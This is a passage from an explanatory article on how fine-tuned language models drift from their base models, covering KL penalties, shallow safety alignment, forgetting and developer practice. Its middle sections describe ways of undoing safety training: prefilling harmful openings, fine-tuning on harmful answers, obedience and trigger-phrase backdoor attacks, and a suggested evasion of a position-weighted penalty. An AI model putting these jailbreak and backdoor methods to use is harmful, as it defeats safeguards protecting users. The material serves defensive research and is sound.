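| Average | 3.3 | 0.9 | 23.0 | 22.2 |

Mathematics scores fell by less than a point on average, although Llama's fell by 7.3. This is consistent with the large loss in performance under KL in Liu and colleagues' comparison. A model can become better at mathematics while staying fairly close to its original way of writing solutions, but it can't reproduce a teacher's arbitrary numbers without changing its predictions for them. Penalties that acted mainly late in training worked less well than early ones.

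The trait figures are averages over all of training, including when the penalty was strongest, so they could partly reflect a delay in learning the trait. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) observed such a delay in a small network that learned to recognise handwritten digits from a teacher's seemingly unrelated outputs. The same early penalty slowed this learning at first, but the learning sped up as the penalty faded. Final accuracy was 49% with the penalty and 55% without it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

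## Where trained models have drifted, and what developers report

Anyone who has the weights of a finished model and its base can measure how the two differ and where in a response the drift is concentrated, whether or not training included an anchor. Researchers need a further experiment to test whether penalising that drift would have prevented any harm.

Researchers locate drift by giving the base and tuned models the same text and comparing their next-token probabilities at each position. The choice of text matters, as it does for an anchor. Using harmful answers shows how each model would continue a reply that had already gone wrong, while using the tuned model's own responses shows how far the base model would have to change to write them.

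### The opening words of a refusal

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared two safety-trained chat models, one from the Llama-2 family and one from the Gemma family, with their base models on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. The KL divergence between the chat and base models was much higher at the first few tokens of the answer than at later ones.

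Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". After such an opening, even a model with no safety training tends to continue with a refusal. When Qi and colleagues started the base models' replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect by changing only the first few words of a reply.

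The protection fails if the model doesn't write the first words of its own reply, and anyone who runs an open model can write them instead. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never answered the harmful requests by default, but it did so 42% of the time when its reply began with five tokens of a harmful answer already written, and 57% of the time with 40.

In theory, a model that fully optimised the penalised objective would return to a refusal even after a harmful opening. But a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening during training, so the reward and the anchor have little effect on how it would continue from one.

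Further fine-tuning can also undo the change quickly. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. The model again diverged most from its original version at the first tokens.

### A penalty weighted by position

These measurements suggested anchoring the first few tokens more firmly than the rest. Let $\ell_t$ be the log-ratio of token $t$ in a training example, with the original chat model as the reference. Qi and colleagues replaced the ordinary fine-tuning loss with

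$$-\sum_t\frac{2}{\beta_t}\ln\sigma(\beta_t\,\ell_t),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The update for each token is the ordinary one multiplied by $2\sigma(-\beta_t\ell_t)$. This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was under the original model. It never becomes negative, so the loss slows drift towards the training examples but doesn't reverse it.

They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become 20 times as likely as before, the factor is about 0.005 with $\beta_t=2$ and 0.85 with $\beta_t=0.1$.

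The table gives the percentage of harmful replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat after each of three attacks. One trains the model on harmful answers, another trains it to see itself as absolutely obedient, and a third trains it to comply when a request contains a trigger phrase. The last column gives accuracy on school mathematics problems after harmless fine-tuning on such problems.

| Training | Harmful answers | Obedience | Trigger phrase | Mathematics |
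|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 25.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88.9 | 79.5 | 90.9 | 41.7 |
| Stronger on the first five tokens | 4.6 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 37.4 |
| 0.1 on every token | 86.2 | 41.6 | 74.4 | 39.4 |
| 0.5 on every token | 7.2 | 17.1 | 24.3 | 34.8 |
| 2 on every token | 0.5 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

A strong penalty on every token gave the best protection but destroyed the model's ability to do mathematics. Concentrating the penalty on the first five tokens kept most of the protection and most of the learning.

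Part of the protection came from raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates. Without this warm-up, the position-weighted penalty left 29.1% of replies harmful after training on harmful answers and 69.6% after the obedience attack. For one harmless task, summarising conversations, nearly all the protection seems to have come from the warm-up. Ordinary fine-tuning on that task raised the rate of harmful replies to 23.4%. The rate was 23.1% with the penalty alone, 3.8% with the warm-up alone and 3.2% with both. However, the warm-up alone gave no protection against training on harmful answers.

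The penalty is weak after the fifth token, so an attacker could also try writing examples that open with a refusal and then comply.

### Looking beyond the opening

Qi and colleagues also tried to make safety training reach further into a response. They fine-tuned the chat model on 256 examples in which the reply often starts with up to 100 harmful tokens and then turns into a refusal. This made the model diverge more from the base at later positions. Attacks that supplied a harmful opening then succeeded only 3% to 5% of the time. But ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers still raised the new model's rate of harmful replies to 55.2%, so deeper safety training did not replace the penalty.

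*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar change when DPO training proceeds in stages. Between positions 20 and 100 of unsafe responses, its measure of how strongly training suppressed each token rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models. The staged models also resisted harmful openings better.

Position is only a rough guide to which tokens matter. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) left the language model's weights unchanged and used a second network to steer its choices at selected tokens. Of the selection methods compared, which included taking the first tokens or random ones, selecting the tokens where the model was most uncertain worked best for both safety and general helpfulness. For some Qwen3 models, steering 20% of the tokens matched or beat the developer's instruction-tuned versions. This shows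 where intervention helps while a model is writing, which may differ from where training has changed it.

Comparing outputs can also miss safety-related information inside the network. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful replies. Harmful and harmless text were much easier to tell apart using the hidden states at that marker than using those at the generated words, and increasingly so as the reply went on. A model may therefore continue a harmful answer even though its hidden states indicate that the answer is harmful.

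### How few tokens carry the gains in reasoning

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers produces a different pattern. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained to solve mathematics problems. One came from DAPO, a training method without a KL penalty, and the other from SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained recipe based on GRPO. They used the trained models' own answers to competition problems and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence at each token:

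$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|M)+\tfrac12D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

Unlike KL, this measure is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69. If the base model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.10, which is about the threshold Meng and colleagues use for a large change.

The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. It tended to be highest near the start of a response and rose slightly at the end, though individual responses varied widely. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions. DAPO's result shows that drift can stay sparse without a KL penalty. The gap between DAPO and SimpleRL doesn't isolate the effect of an anchor, because the recipes differed in other ways, such as how much each update could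 raise a token's probability.

To test how much the changed positions mattered, Meng and colleagues generated text with one model but drew the next token from the other wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. They increased the number of swaps until accuracy roughly matched the other model's. The table shows results on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The token counts are averages per response and exclude swaps that produced the same token.

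| Writer | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens changed | Share of response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

This result partly follows from the design. If two models nearly agree everywhere else, swapping every token on which they disagree turns one into a close copy of the other. It is more informative that so few swaps were needed and that accuracy changed gradually as their number rose. Many of the substituted tokens also looked like reasonable alternatives to a human reader, so the visible size of a wording change was a poor guide to its effect on the answer.

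Training mostly favoured tokens that were already likely under the base model. At positions with a large divergence, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's most likely tokens at these positions had a base probability below 1%.

Meng and colleagues tested an approach these findings might suggest, which is to concentrate training on the tokens that are changing most. Increasing the reward signal at tokens whose probabilities had shifted most in recent updates raised average accuracy on three sets of competition problems from 42.5% to 45.1%. Emphasising the tokens that had shifted least raised it to 44.9%, so the experiment gives little reason to favour either choice.

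Two kinds of drift can occur while the divergence stays near zero. A model's style can change slightly across a whole response, as in the earlier shift between two synonyms, where the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only about 0.002 per token. Rare words can also disappear. If a model's probability of writing "wait" falls from 1% to 0.1%, the divergence is again about 0.002.

In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that losing such words matters because "wait", "however" and "perhaps" often begin a new line of reasoning. They found that GRPO gradually stopped sampling these words at low probability and that performance later levelled off and collapsed. Their remedy applies a forward-KL penalty only to a token that is among the least likely in the batch, belongs to a response with a below-average reward,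 and has at least 2% of the probability of the model's top choice. The last condition is meant to exclude words that make no sense in context.

The penalty compares the model with a filtered copy of its own recent predictions, so it protects rare tokens without keeping the model close to its starting point. On five mathematics benchmarks, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 60.2%, 2.7 points above the best earlier method. Adding randomness everywhere led to an even faster collapse, which supports protecting rare tokens directly.

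### Whether drift on a new task predicts forgetting

An anchor can prevent forgetting only if drift on the training prompts is related to performance on other tasks. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this in *RL's Razor* by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. Some runs used supervised fine-tuning and others used reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When performance on the new task was equal, the models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten less.

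They then looked for a measure that could predict forgetting under both methods. They trained a small network to recognise clothing and handwritten digits, then trained it only to tell odd digits from even ones, counting any even digit as a correct answer for an even image. Forward KL on the new task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, and reverse KL explained 93%. Distances between hidden states explained 52% to 55%, and changes in the weights explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

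Their explanation is that reinforcement learning samples from the model itself, so it favours correct answers that already have a high probability under the model. Suppose the network is given an even digit, and any even label counts as correct. It assigns "4" a probability of 30%, "6" 19%, "8" 1% and the odd digits 50%. Keeping only the correct answers in their old proportions gives 60%, 38% and 2%, for a reverse KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69. Supervised training on the label "8" gives a divergence of 4.61, although both networks are always right.

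Two further experiments supported this explanation. A model trained by supervised learning on labels chosen to minimise the divergence forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. On the science questions, reinforcement learning that used only correct samples behaved much like GRPO, so the advantage of reinforcement learning didn't depend on penalising wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning converges to the closest correct solution, but the proof assumes a convex set of possible policies, which neural networks generally don't have.

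*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found in simulations that reinforcement learning preserves old behaviour better than supervised training when the starting distribution has several separate peaks, but that supervised training can forget less when the distribution has only one. In robot models, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that training on the model's own samples was not enough to prevent forgetting, and that a large pretrained model and LoRA were also important. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of a Qwen model's internal circuits than supervised fine-tuning did, and suggests that this difference helps explain forgetting that output KL does not fully explain.

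*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) poses a more direct challenge. It measured the KL divergence on training data for two language models. On a dataset of facts mostly new to the models, larger divergence correlated with more forgetting of mathematics and instruction-following (0.22 to 0.54). On biomedical questions, three of the four correlations were negative. Each correlation covers only a handful of fine-tuning methods, so neither pattern is firm.

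The same study tested a KL penalty during supervised fine-tuning on the unfamiliar facts, with mixed results. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 37% in mathematics before training, 24% after ordinary fine-tuning and 36% with the penalty. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 50%, 24% and 28%. The models declined most in skills they had gained after pretraining. The larger model had scored 27% in mathematics before that later training, so its drift from the reference was partly a return to its pretrained state.

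Averages can also hide severe forgetting. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models that handle text and images, one task at a time. Average performance on other tasks hardly changed because science and reasoning scores improved, but accuracy on an object-counting test fell by up to 67% of its original value. Every existing method they tried, including GRPO with a KL penalty, lost at least 36% on some benchmark.

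Their own anchor compares the trained and original models on sequences of random tokens. It measures the distance between the average embeddings of the two models' predicted next tokens, so replacing a word with a near-synonym adds little to the distance. It also gives more weight to positions where the original model was choosing among a few plausible tokens. With this anchor, the largest loss on any benchmark ranged from 0.1% to 9.1% across nine combinations of task and model size. With enough random sequences, it did at least as well as an anchor using carefully chosen real examples. According to the theory behind the method, however, random text can prevent incidental damage to unrelated abilities, but protecting abilities close to the new task requires relevant examples.

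### What developers report about KL penalties

Some developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty for moving away from the initial model. *DAPO* (2025) states that the penalty suits training on human preferences, where the aim is to change behaviour while staying close to the initial model. The paper calls it unnecessary for a model learning to reason at length, which may move far from where it started. *DAPO* also replaces the learned reward model with a rule that checks the final answer, which leaves less room for reward hacking. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long solutions, follows *DAPO* in removing the penalty.

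Large drift from the base is a reason to expect an anchor to interfere, but the drift could still be harmful. The case for dropping the penalty depends more on how reliable the reward is. DAPO describes large drift, while Meng and colleagues found that most positions barely changed. These findings are compatible because a few hundred changed tokens in a long response can add up to a large divergence. DAPO still limits how far each update can move a token's probability, which slows drift without penalising the total.

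DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, kept the penalty but varied its strength. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), different domains benefit from different strengths, and a weak penalty or none can give better results in mathematics. The company also corrected the $K_3$ estimator by multiplying it by each token's importance weight and differentiating the product. In the earlier flattery example, this would raise the slope from 0.49 to the exact value of 1.15. The correction works token by token, so it still doesn't penalize a token for the divergence that follows it.

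DeepSeek also trains on reasoning, software tasks and human preferences in one combined stage, because training on them one after another tends to cause forgetting. To limit drift, it ignores responses with below-average rewards if the current model has moved too far from the recent copy that wrote them.

These reports date from 2025, so practice may have changed, and they come from developers who publish their methods. The companies behind the leading closed models disclose little about whether they use an anchor, how strong it is or which prompts it covers. Outsiders can't measure the drift themselves, because comparing next-token probabilities at every position requires access to both the finished model and its base.
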